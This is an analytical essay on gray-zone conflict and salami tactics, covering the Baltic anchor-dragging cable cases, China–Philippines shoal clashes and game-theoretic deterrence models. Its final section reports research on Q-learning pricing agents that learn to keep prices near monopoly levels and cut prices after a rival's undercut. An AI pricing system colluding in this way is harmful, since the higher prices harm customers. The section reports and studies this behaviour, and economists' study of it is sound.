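Finnish prosecutors accused the officers of the tanker Eagle S of neglecting a winch that they knew to be in poor repair, according to the Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025). They never alleged that the officers had set out to cut cables. The court found that the anchor had fallen because its securing mechanism failed, and dismissed the case. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries can prosecute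 them for an "incident of navigation". A claim of accident could therefore move the case from Helsinki to the Cook Islands, Georgia or India.

The Helsinki Court of Appeal largely reversed the decision in August 2026. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges accepted that the anchor could have fallen by accident, but did not accept that explanation for what the crew did next. When the Finnish authorities contacted the ship, the crew falsely replied that both anchors were up and secure, and the Eagle S sailed on for more than three hours, severing four more cables. The ruling settled only that Finland could try the officers, who denied the charges and had by then left the country. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the central question was whether damage to cables can count as an incident of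 navigation.

The evidence of intent is stronger in the case of the Fitburg, a cargo ship that damaged two telecommunications cables on 31 December 2025 while sailing from St Petersburg to Haifa. Finland seized it the same day. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain to two years and ten months. The crew had raised the anchor before leaving port, and its locking mechanism worked. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* (2026) reports the court's finding that the anchor went down again before the ship left Russian waters. The ship then dragged it for about 130 kilometres across nine cables and a gas pipeline, and the boatswain helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the Finns contacted the ship.

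Both men denied wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026) reports that the prosecution did not allege that the captain explicitly ordered the anchor lowered, but the court found that both men must have known it was dragging. Their knowledge doesn't show that anyone in Moscow told them to drag it. On the day of the seizure, Finland's police chief declined to speculate about a state's involvement, and the Kremlin had denied damaging cables in earlier cases. Russian direction of the Baltic cable breaks remains unproven, and many of them could plausibly have been accidents.

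The same newspaper report mentions about 200 acts of sabotage and other hostile activity across Europe that the Associated Press has tracked and Western officials blame on Russia. That total can't settle the matter as 40 incidents in 400 weeks could, because it includes only incidents that officials had already attributed to Russia. A useful measure would be the number of cable breaks from all causes, relative to the amount of shipping traffic. Even that would be hard to interpret, because Russia exports oil on old ships with obscure owners to get around sanctions. If those ships drop their anchors more often than others, Russia is raising the accident rate without ordering any accidents.

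NATO's response allowed for uncertainty about intent. When the allies announced extra Baltic patrols in January 2025, they said they were deeply concerned by actions that damaged undersea infrastructure, "be they negligent or malicious", but they condemned only sabotage. Patrols and seizures can stop a ship dragging its anchor without proof of what its captain intended. The courts are slower and have so far punished only sailors.

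### Open violations in the South China Sea

China does much less to hide its role in the South China Sea. Its coast guard ships are easy to identify, and both sides film their encounters. Beijing usually admits what it did but calls it law enforcement in its own waters, or says the other side started it.

In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs that both countries claim, and Chinese patrol ships blocked it. After two months the Philippines withdrew its ships. It says China had agreed to leave too, which China denies. Chinese ships stayed, and China has controlled the shoal ever since. China's responsibility was clear from the start. The Philippines went to an international tribunal, which in 2016 rejected China's sweeping claims to the waters of the South China Sea but did not decide who owns the shoal. China ignored the ruling.

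China has recently strengthened its position at Scarborough Shoal, where it declared a nature reserve in September 2025. By June 2026 the Philippines had counted eight new buoys, antennas and other structures there in less than a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026). The largest was a floating platform in the lagoon, which Beijing called a research facility. The Philippine coast guard's spokesman recalled that in 1995 China had described its first structures on nearby Mischief Reef as shelters for fishermen, and that the reef now has a runway and missiles. He could show that China had installed the platform, but not what it would become.

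The Philippines keeps a foothold at Second Thomas Shoal with the Sierra Madre, a rusting warship that it ran aground there in 1999 and keeps manned as a tripwire. The American treaty commitment to the Philippines applies to an "armed attack", so Chinese crews have used methods that may not count as one, including water cannon. In June 2024 a Chinese boarding party with knives and axes stopped a supply mission to the ship, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. A senior Philippine official suggested that the clash was probably a misunderstanding or an accident, but three days later the defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, said it was deliberate. A few weeks earlier President Marcos had said that a "willful act" that killed a Filipino would come very close to an act of war, so calling the clash an accident would also spare his government a hard decision.

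On 20 July 2026 the Philippines accused Chinese coast guards at the same shoal of hitting a sailor on the head with a wooden baton. LB.ua's *Китай провів військові і морські патрулювання біля спірної мілини у Південнокитайському морі* (2026) reports both this accusation and China's version, in which two boats from the Sierra Madre rammed a Chinese patrol boat and their crews attacked with oars and long poles. Both accounts put the same people at the scene but differ on who struck first. Within days the two countries clashed twice more, at Scarborough Shoal. Mint's *China Coast Guard Reports Third Clash With Philippines This Week* (2026) reports that Trump promised Marcos he would raise the matter with China's president, Xi Jinping, and that the US Navy published a photograph of an aircraft carrier on its way to the South China Sea.

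A Reuters timeline in The Straits Times' *Rift deepens between the Philippines, China over South China Sea* (2026) lists two more incidents reported by the Philippines, a ramming on 18 September and the obstruction of another supply mission a week later. On 23 October Teodoro drew a much more precise line than Marcos had, saying that an attempt to tow away the Sierra Madre would be an act of war. His line covers the loss of the ship, but not a blockade that makes it too hard to supply. UA.News' *China holds drone drills near disputed shoals* reports that China's defence ministry told Manila to "recognize reality" and not to test Beijing's resolve.

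Filipino officers try to track Chinese pressure by counting ships. Between 9 and 16 November 2026, when Manila was hosting a regional summit, they recorded 19 Chinese vessels in waters the Philippines claims. The following week they recorded 48. In the Daily Tribune's *Chinese vessels in WPS surge to 48 after ASEAN Summit* (2026), the military's spokesman infers that China had reduced its presence for the summit, but admits that he has only two weeks of figures. He is right to be cautious, since nobody can tell from two counts whether the first was unusually low or the second unusually high.

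China reversed the usual pattern of accusation and denial when it announced that it had carried out combat-readiness patrols around Scarborough Shoal on 29 November. The Philippine military replied that it had watched Chinese ships near the shoal all day and had seen no such patrol. It accused China of trying to project "an illusion of presence, authority, and effective control", according to the Daily Tribune's *AFP calls out China over alleged Scarborough Shoal patrols* (2026). A challenger who wants others to accept his control of a place has a reason to claim more violations than he commits. The Philippine military has an interest in denying that control, so neither side's account settles whether the patrol took place.

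After 14 years, China holds Scarborough Shoal and the Philippines still holds the Sierra Madre, its grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal. The Philippines had no troops stationed at Scarborough, which fits the idea that stationing troops as a tripwire helps. But two shoals are a small sample, and China may have wanted one more than the other.

### Is "gray zone" a useful term?

Journalists and officials often call all four cases gray-zone conflicts, but the cases differ so much that critics find the term too broad to guide policy. Echevarria (2015), in *How Should We Think about “Gray-Zone” Wars?*, complains that strategists repeat such labels "more out of habit than reflection", though he allows that the labels may have begun as a way to get busy policymakers' attention.

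Echevarria keeps the term nonetheless, but narrows its meaning. A gray-zone war involves force that stays below the threshold of NATO's Article 5, the collective defence clause, and below the level of violence that would prompt a UN Security Council resolution. On this definition, the gray zone depends as much on the defender's laws and institutions as on the challenger's actions. That helps to explain why Western governments found Crimea so awkward. Thousands of soldiers had clearly seized a peninsula, but Article 5 did not apply because Ukraine was not a NATO member. Echevarria notes that the West could in principle redraw these boundaries, though he thinks it would be extraordinarily difficult.

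He proposes treating such conflicts as a mixture of coercion and deterrence, and planning for both below the level of war. This describes each side's aims more clearly, but it is still very general. A government that wants to deter chemical attacks needs inspectors who can reach the site quickly. If the problem is unmarked soldiers, it needs to identify them within days, before they finish their operation. Better evidence would do little at Scarborough Shoal, where most clashes are already on film. For undersea cables, the International Cable Protection Committee wants countries to enforce stricter standards for ships, which would reduce the damage even if all of it were accidental.

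The label can also prejudge intent. If an official records every broken cable as a "gray-zone attack," the list will look like evidence of a campaign, even if some of the breaks were accidents. Echevarria says that gray-zone wars were probably designed to stay below Western thresholds. That may be true of operations that a government planned, but damage caused by a captain who neglects to raise his anchor also stays below the Article 5 threshold, so staying below it does not by itself show intent.

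## Which defences hold against gradual encroachment

A threat of war gives little protection against violations too small to be worth a war. A defender can put obstacles in the challenger's way in advance, or choose responses limited enough that she would actually carry them out. Challengers have found ways around most of these defences, all of which have drawbacks.

### Tripwires and denial

In the ten-slice example, the defender let slices go because each was worth 10 and she would lose 35 by retaliating. Suppose she now stations a few soldiers on every slice as a tripwire, so that the challenger cannot take one without killing or capturing them. If she counts that as a further loss of 30, she would lose 40 by accepting, which is more than 35, so she will fight. The soldiers do not need to win for this to work. Schelling wrote that the small Allied garrison in West Berlin could die in a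 way that guaranteed the action could not stop there.

A tripwire returns the decision to escalate to the challenger, who must shoot first. But its success depends on how the defender would react to her soldiers' deaths. If she counted them as a loss of only 20, she would still give way and lose both the soldiers and the slice. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small tripwire forces often fail to deter, partly because deaths may not force a government to intervene and partly because an attacker may overrun the force before help arrives.

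Altman is more favourable to tripwires, which he thinks are often the best tool against faits accomplis, with West Berlin as the precedent. He considers it a serious vulnerability that Japan has no troops on the Senkaku Islands, which Japan holds and China claims. But he acknowledges that landing troops there would be risky, and that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation and even a fait accompli. Troops from a local ally may not be enough to deter an attack, and American troops may not be worth the danger and expense.

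A challenger can also bypass a tripwire. At Second Thomas Shoal, Chinese ships have obstructed supplies to the grounded Sierra Madre without attacking it. Altman warns that China could take outposts in the Spratly Islands without firing a shot while their occupants were away sheltering from severe weather.

Denial means making the violation hard to carry out. In Maass's model, a challenger who is certain that the defender will accept a fait accompli still stays away if he would lose more from it than he could gain. Denial can therefore work even when the challenger thinks the defender will never fight. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass prefers denial to a mere tripwire for this reason. His example is NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states, which he thinks will deter best if they improve the local defences. The Berlin airlift also worked by denial, since the blockade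 failed once aircraft could carry enough food and coal. The political scientists Schram and Kenkel (2024) cite it as a crisis in which such capabilities were pivotal, although both sides also ran some risk of escalation.

Denial is expensive because the challenger chooses where to act. A defender with forty exposed islands has to fortify all forty, or the challenger will take one she missed. Maass concedes that salami tactics usually target places of minor importance to the defender, which are the places she is least willing to spend money on. Altman recommends concentrating on deterring and reversing faits accomplis rather than defending against them. His advice seems sounder for forty empty islands, but denial may be better for a single strait or road.

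In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram models conventional wars that can turn nuclear by accident. He finds that accounting for this danger may require larger conventional forces, which casts doubt on whether a nuclear-armed defender can save money by keeping small forces and relying on the risk of escalation for deterrence.

### Proportionate response

*Salami Tactics* also urges governments to prepare more ways to retaliate with little harm to themselves, such as economic measures, cyber operations or a fait accompli of their own against an unconnected interest. Maass's inequality shows why this helps. The defender retaliates when r, the harm she incurs by retaliating, is less than v(i + x), where v is her chance of reversing the slice, i is the size of the slice and x is the further loss she fears. If her only response has a fixed r of 35, she will let small slices pass.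 If she instead has responses of every size, so that r is always a fraction k of i, she retaliates whenever k is less than v, even if she fears no further losses. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the slice, so the challenger cannot avoid retaliation by taking smaller slices.

James Friedman entered GRUDGER, a strategy that punishes a single defection for ever, in Axelrod's tournament. That threat is hard to believe from anyone who would also suffer from the punishment. In 1990 Friedman and the economist Larry Samuelson showed that gentler threats, in the form of continuous reaction functions, can sustain cooperation in repeated games if the players are patient enough. A reaction function is a rule that sets a player's next action according to what has just happened. It is continuous if a slightly larger violation draws only a slightly larger response, so there is no threshold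 at which the response suddenly jumps. Their equilibria are also subgame perfect, meaning that each player would want to carry out the punishment when the time came.

A simple game shows how such a rule deters. In each round, a challenger and a defender can each give the other up to 100 units. Each unit lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, so full cooperation earns each of them 200 a round. The defender gives whatever the challenger gave in the round before. If the challenger withholds 10 units, he saves 10 now and loses 30 in the next round, and if he withholds one, he saves 1 and loses 3. He gains nothing by withholding any amount, as long as he gives the next round at least a third of the weight he gives this one.

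The rule is vulnerable to what biologists call short-changing, giving slightly less than one's partner. Suppose the defender goes first in each round and matches the challenger's last contribution exactly, while the challenger always gives 2 per cent less than he has just received. Neither side sees a large drop in any one round, but contributions halve in about 35 rounds and fall to 13 per cent of their original level after 100.

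The challenger gains from short-changing only in the first round, when he receives 300 and gives 98, which leaves him 202 instead of 200. In the second he earns just under 198, and his earnings keep falling. Even in an endless game he would collect only 10,100, which steady cooperation would earn him in 51 rounds. But he would still finish ahead of the defender, who would collect 9,700. Short-changing therefore suits a player who is about to leave, or one who cares more about beating a rival than about his own total. *Salami Tactics* describes long-standing rivals as preoccupied with such relative gains.

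Exact matching fails because it does nothing to raise contributions once they fall. If the defender instead gave the challenger's last contribution plus a tenth of the gap between it and 100, the decline would stop with her giving about 85 and him giving 83. She would still earn slightly less than he did, 164 a round against 171, but both would earn far more than under exact matching. Each unit he withheld would still reduce his earnings by 2.7 in the next round, enough to deter a patient challenger.

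Another safeguard is to start small and contribute more only when the partner keeps pace, a strategy called "raising the stakes". It limits how much a partner who cheats early can take. *The development of cooperative relationships* describes an experiment in which people chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled the donations. The subjects gave more over successive rounds, as the strategy predicts, and strongly tended to match changes in their partner's donations. This matching could also lead them to give less and less if a partner slowly short-changed them.

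Evolution may not favour the generous correction either. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* finds that a generous strategy earns the highest possible payoff against its own type, but that uncooperative strategies can always invade the equilibrium.

### Running accounts

A defender who adds up violations removes the advantage of keeping each one small, because ten small violations count as much as one large one. Adams's program did this in Axelrod's tournament by starting to punish at the fourth defection. But if accidents happen, a count that never resets will eventually reach any fixed limit, even against an honest partner.

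In the 1980s, the economist Roy Radner worked out a solution for an employer who can see an employee's results but not his effort. Under this review strategy, the employer adds up the results over a long period and compares the total with what she would expect from honest work. She punishes only if the total falls short by more than a set allowance. After the review and any punishment, she starts a new period with a clean record.

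The allowance has to cover bad luck. Suppose an honest neighbour accidentally damages a fence in 10 per cent of weeks. The owner sets her limit at the expected number of accidents plus two standard deviations, so an honest neighbour exceeds it about 2 per cent of the time. Her slack is the difference between the expected number and the limit. She responds as soon as the count exceeds the limit.

| Weeks in a review | Expected accidents | Limit | Slack | Slack per 100 weeks | Incidents before she responds, if he does damage every week |
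|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| 400 | 40 | 52 | 12 | 3 | 53 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 184 | 24 | 1.5 | 185 |

A dishonest neighbour can use the slack without being punished. He keeps his own count, behaves well until the review period is nearly over, and then does as much deliberate damage as the limit still allows. In a typical 100 weeks he commits about six deliberate violations, and more if he has had few accidents. The owner can remove the deadline by always counting the last 100 weeks, but she still has to allow the slack.

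Longer reviews make the slack a smaller share of the total, because chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of weeks. This is why Radner could show that review strategies come close to full cooperation when the players are very patient. But a longer review gives the owner less protection against a neighbour who does not try to hide. With a 1,600-week review, he can do damage every week for three and a half years before she responds. She could run a short review and a long one at the same time and respond when either reached its limit, but this would produce more false alarms.

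She also needs to know the accident rate, as with the severed cables. If she estimates it at 12 per cent when it is 10, he can commit two more violations in every 100 weeks without consequence, and he gets slightly more slack as well.

### Forgiveness when accidents happen

A defender who responds to each violation separately has to allow for accidents too. *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task*, a review of medical literature, explains that TIT FOR TAT cannot reverse mutual defection once it is established. With the payoffs used in Axelrod's tournament, mistakes, however rare, reduce two copies of TIT FOR TAT to a long-run average of 2.25 points a move, the same as two players moving at random.

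Per Molander showed in 1985 how often a player can forgive defections without encouraging them. Suppose the defender plays TIT FOR TAT but forgives each defection with probability g. A challenger who defects once scores 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. When he cooperates on the next move, she retaliates with probability 1 − g, and he loses 3 points if she does. A patient challenger therefore has no reason to defect as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so the defender can forgive up to one defection in three. If mistakes reverse 1 per cent of moves, two players who forgive a third of defections average about 2.97 points a move, close to the 3 they would score with uninterrupted cooperation.

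Forgiving more often would invite exploitation. If she forgave half his defections, he could average 3.25 by alternating between defection and cooperation. Randomness also matters, because forgiving one defection in three at random leaves him unsure each time. TIT FOR TWO TATS always forgives a single defection, so TESTER could exploit it without risk. She does not need to judge his excuses, because she forgives deliberate and accidental defections at the same rate.

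Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout held a tournament in 1991 in which contributions varied in size and were subject to random errors. The winning program was generous and kept contributing fully as long as its partner's contribution appeared to stay above a set level. TIT FOR TAT finished well behind. The set level is another form of slack, and a challenger who knew the level could keep his contributions just above it. But in Knight and colleagues' rerun with accidents, less cooperative programs tended to do better. How much forgiveness helps seems to depend on how many of the other players would abuse it.

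### Roll-back and publicity

In the fence calculation, a roll-back halved the neighbour's expected gain because each new step put the gains from earlier steps at risk. Argentina similarly lost its base on Southern Thule by invading the Falklands.

Roll-back is difficult because the defender has to start the confrontation. It also requires the challenger to give something up, which makes it compellence rather than deterrence. *Salami Tactics* points out that challengers try to change conditions on the ground irreversibly, which gives the defender a reason to act before the change is complete.

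A defender who cannot recover what she has lost may be able to take something else. Altman suggests that if China seized only the largest of the Senkakus, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still vacant. Japan would then not have to choose between attacking and merely protesting, but soldiers from both countries would be on neighbouring islands, with more chances to clash.

Publicity can bring in allies and courts that would not otherwise respond. Maass (2025) wants international law to make gray-zone operations harder in advance instead of punishing states afterwards. He would define "gray zone aggression", make its unconventional methods crimes, and set up joint bodies to improve attribution and support cross-border policing. *Europe's Next Catastrophe Will Be No Accident*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, puts more weight on speed. It argues that allies should attribute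 attacks to Russia without waiting for a court ruling and keep a "standing, predictable menu of consequences" ready.

Preparing a set of responses in advance would make the threat of a proportionate response more credible. But the Baltic cable cases show the danger of assigning blame quickly, since American and European officials soon came to think that several of the breaks were accidents. A government that had already punished Russia for them would have found it harder to persuade its allies the next time.

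Publicity can also hurt the defender. If she announces a violation and then does nothing, other challengers learn that she tolerates it. Britain avoided this over Southern Thule by keeping quiet, but its secrecy also hid the submarine it had sent, which was the stronger part of its response.

### How better small responses can weaken the threat of war

Many of these defences aim to make the defender better at responding on a small scale. Schram (2020) argues in *When Deterrence Fails* that this can leave her worse off. In his model, a challenger invests in something that will make him stronger, such as a nuclear programme. The defender can accept the programme, go to war to stop it, or use limited force to set it back, which Schram calls "hassling". The challenger knows only roughly how good she is at hassling.

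Let t be the size of his programme, F her skill at hassling, and A and D the costs of war to the challenger and the defender, as shares of what they are disputing. She is indifferent between hassling and war when

t = A + D + F/4.

This is her threshold for war. It rises with her skill at hassling, because if she can hassle effectively and with little effort, she has less reason to go to war over a programme of any given size.

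In one of Schram's numerical examples, A is 0.4 and D is 0.1. There is a 20 per cent chance that the defender is the less skilled type and an 80 per cent chance that she is the more skilled type. The challenger can choose a cautious programme, which would not lead to war with either type, or a bold one, which would make the less skilled type attack. The table shows the results before and after a public improvement in the defender's ability to hassle. The averages follow from Schram's formulas.

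| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cautious programme | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Size of the bold programme | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Challenger's average payoff, cautious | 0.395 | 0.17 |
| Challenger's average payoff, bold | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| His choice | Cautious | Bold |
| Chance of war | 0% | 20% |
| Defender's average payoff | 0.44 | 0.40 |

After the improvement, hassling does so much damage to a cautious programme that the challenger prefers to gamble on a much larger one, which before would have gained him little and might have started a war. Both he and the defender end up worse off than before the improvement.

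The defender can also lose without a war, by becoming easier to predict. A challenger who cannot tell how skilled she is must hold back in case she is the type that would fight. If a public improvement makes the two types more alike, he can push further. In Schram's other example, the challenger increases his programme from 0.625 to 0.7, and the more skilled type's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475. Schram proves that emboldening and predictability are the only ways in which better hassling can harm the defender in this model. Harm here means that no type gains and at least one loses. He does not claim that better hassling always harms her. A defender who could wreck any programme with almost no loss to herself might discourage challengers from starting one.

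Schram applies the emboldening argument to Iraq. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in Operation Desert Fox because Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors. Schram argues that Saddam Hussein came to see more bombing as the most likely response to defiance and invasion as a remote possibility. Saddam therefore kept the inspectors out, although this made Iraq's weapons programme appear larger than it was.

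After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, and that he had worried more about exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. In a recorded conversation, one of his advisers predicted that the Americans would use air strikes instead of sending troops because of their experience in Somalia. Saddam may have defied the United States, despite believing it would act, because he expected it to act from the air.

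Schram acknowledges that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been less effective at bombing. American leaders also became much readier to invade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a gamble that looked reasonable in 1998 may have become reckless for reasons unrelated to air power. Saddam let the inspectors return in November 2002, when invasion had become a serious possibility, and the United States invaded four months later anyway. His change of policy fits Schram's view that the threat of war is the stronger deterrent, but the model does not explain why the war came after he had given way on inspections.

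### Gray-zone conflict as a sign of deterrence

Schram, J. Andrés Gannon, Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and three student co-authors have also studied why capable states fight in the gray zone. Their *Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022) suggests that such conflict may be a success for deterrence, not the failure many observers see, because a challenger who limits his violence for fear of war is getting less than he wants. The paper proposes testing whether he shows more restraint where the threat of war is greater. If he does, deterrence is working. If the threat makes no difference, he probably prefers gray-zone methods anyway.

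Delafield and colleagues compare three Russian interventions. Estonia had been in NATO for three years when Russia launched cyberattacks against it in 2007. Georgia had only a loose promise of membership in 2008, and Russia openly sent in large conventional forces. In Ukraine, which was outside NATO but bordered several members, Russia disguised its troops in 2014 and supported separatists. Delafield and colleagues also analysed 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018, and found that they were less intense against NATO members. In the fuller academic version, *The Shadow of Deterrence*, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) conclude more cautiously that NATO's deterrent threat appears to be part of the reason for Russia's restraint.

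The comparison of Georgia with Ukraine is the weakest part of the argument. Russia was more open in Georgia, but the fighting there lasted five days and killed fewer than a thousand people, while the war in eastern Ukraine had killed about 14,000 by the end of 2021. By that measure, Russia showed less restraint in Ukraine. NATO members may also differ from other targets in ways unrelated to the alliance, such as better policing or fewer local groups for Russia to support.

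If this argument is right and gray-zone conflict is a challenger's second choice, defeating him there may push him towards open war. On 16 January 2022, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022), in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?*, applied this reasoning to Russia's troop build-up on Ukraine's border. Ukraine had received $2.5 billion in American defensive aid since 2014 and was gradually winning against the separatists. Russia could accept defeat, delay it by carrying on as before, or invade. The paper did not predict which option Russia would choose. Russia invaded on 24 February.

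The invasion is what one would expect from their theory, but that does not prove that Ukraine's success caused it. Putin may have wanted to control Ukraine whatever happened in the Donbas, and he may have expected a quick victory. Echevarria's *Weaponizing Risk* (2025) gives a compatible account of NATO's part in the failure. He argues that the alliance had designed its measures mainly for gray-zone attacks like those of 2014, not for a large-scale invasion, and that Russian deterrence limited what NATO was prepared to do.

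The January article suggests that tolerating gray-zone conflict may sometimes be prudent, since it can relieve pressure without a war. This is risky for a defender facing salami tactics, because each violation she tolerates may lead the challenger to believe the threshold is higher. Delafield and colleagues recommend strengthening defences at every level, so that a challenger who cannot win in the gray zone does not find open war more attractive. Ukraine could not do this alone in 2022. It had become much better at fighting separatists, but it had no nuclear weapons and no ally bound by treaty to fight for it.

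## What reinforcement learning produces in place of a threshold

Each program in Axelrod's tournament punished at a point its programmer had chosen. In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an agent a list of possible actions and a score to maximise, but nobody chooses the point at which it punishes. The agent tries actions and repeats those that score well, so its response when a partner violates an arrangement depends on what it did or did not experience in training.

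Economists have measured this most carefully in programs that set prices. Two firms that both keep their prices high have an unspoken arrangement. If one breaks it by undercutting the other, its rival can punish it with a price war. This cooperation hurts customers, but the firms face the same incentives as the players in the yearly game described at the start.

### Two firms and a table of estimates

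Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms. In every period, each firm picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 without knowing what the other is about to pick. A unit costs 1 to make. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells this many units:

e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1).

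A lower price attracts customers from the rival, and also people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The two firms earn the most in total when both charge the monopoly price, 1.93. When both charge the competitive price, 1.47, neither could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many prices in between, so a firm can violate the arrangement by a little or a lot.

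Each firm uses Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. It remembers only the two prices of the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. The agent normally finds the row for its current situation and charges the price with the highest estimate. It then observes its profit, π, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

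new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (π + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row).

An agent can learn through the last term that an undercut is unprofitable. If the rival responds with low prices, the estimates in the next row become low, which lowers the estimate for the undercut.

The agent also has to experiment to learn about prices it does not already favour. At first it picks every price at random. The chance of a random price then falls steadily, to 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. At the end the programmer can switch off learning and experimentation, which leaves a frozen policy, a fixed list of 225 responses. Firms would probably use agents in roughly this form because Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market, as *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out.

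### Why training is thin where partners rarely go

With these settings, random experimentation alone takes the agent to each cell about 20 times, but most of these visits come too early to teach it how the rival will respond to an undercut. To reach a particular cell purely by chance, both firms must pick the right prices at random in one period, and the agent must pick the right price at random in the next. Half of all such visits occur in the first 58,000 periods, when the rival is still choosing at random at least 79 per cent of the time. Frick (2026) similarly argues in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that agents cannot learn to collude until they experiment less, because there is no scope for punishment while a rival prices at random.

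By the time the rival's behavior has stabilized, the agent rarely experiments. After a million periods, it makes two random choices in a row about once in 3,000 periods, and three in a row about once in 160,000. It will sometimes try a single undercut and see the immediate reply, but it will hardly ever try a planned sequence of undercuts.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) calls this narrowing of experience a "visitation funnel". As experimentation fades, the two agents spend nearly all their time at or near their usual prices and correct only the cells they use there. The other cells keep their starting values or reflect only a few samples.

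If too little experience is the problem, a bigger table should make it worse. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso divided the same price range more and more finely while keeping training at two million periods. On a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), the average price fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100, as they had predicted. Calvano and colleagues found a much smaller effect. With 100 prices, their agents still earned 70 per cent of the possible extra profit, whereas a price of 0.24 on the scale yields about 37 per cent. They trained until the agents' choices stopped changing, however long that took, which may explain the difference. But in their experiments too, punishment became mild and undercutting was often profitable when a third firm entered and left the market at random, which enlarged the table and made the market less predictable.

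*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) analyses the extreme case of agents that have never tried undercutting. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, and both firms happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. The estimate for that price rises above zero because it earns a profit, while the estimates for all other prices stay at zero. When experimentation ends, both firms keep charging the high price forever, although neither has punished the other or learned that undercutting pays. The same accident could instead keep them at the competitive price. The proof shows only that these outcomes are possible, and such a long run of identical choices is very unlikely.

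### Apparent punishment

Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of agents. On average, the pairs earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that monopoly prices would bring over competitive prices. The agents had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate except through their prices.

To find out what kept prices high, the experimenters forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period and then let both follow their tables again. The rival cut its own price in the next period. Both agents then raised their prices, usually returning to their original levels after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced agent lost more from the undercut than it gained.

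They also tried every possible size of cut. When both agents had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced agent had gone down to 1.43 or taken the smallest available step, to 1.74. An agent like this appears to have an implicit threshold at the smallest violation it can observe, which would make it a poor target for salami tactics.

Two more experiments supported the idea that punishment kept prices high. Agents that gave no weight to the future, which no threat could deter, learned to charge close to the competitive price. So did agents with no memory, which could not punish rivals because they did not know what those rivals had done. Calvano and colleagues concluded that any opponent, however clever, would have "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms" once they were trained.

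### The audit of 2026

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, for two million periods each, and froze their tables. They first repeated the 2020 test and got the same result. The rival's price fell after a forced undercut in 1,013 pairs, and in 946 pairs (92 per cent) the undercut did not pay. On average, the undercut earned an extra 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterwards. They then ran several tests of whether the price drop was really a punishment.

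In one test they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which gives the rival more customers. The rival reacted much as it had to an undercut. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs it cut its price, on average from 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered. This is as if the woman with the garden fence sued her neighbour for moving it towards his own house. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had reported the same behaviour in 2024. The behaviour doesn't rule out punishment, since an agent can punish any departure from the usual prices, but it means the price cut is not specifically a response to being cheated.

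The drop may be partly left over from early training. Calvano and colleagues filled their starting tables with the profits an agent would earn if its rival priced at random, and the best price against such a rival is 1.58. An agent that learned nothing more about unusual situations would therefore cut its price from 1.78 to 1.58 after any disturbance, which would look like punishment. The drop they observed, to about 1.54, was only slightly deeper.

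The return to high prices also has a simpler explanation than forgiveness. Once both tables are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, and with only 225 possible pairs, play must eventually repeat itself. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed every starting point and found that, in 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, all 225 led to the same final price or cycle of prices. These agents would return to their usual prices after an undercut, a price rise or a typing error, because every pair of prices leads back to them.

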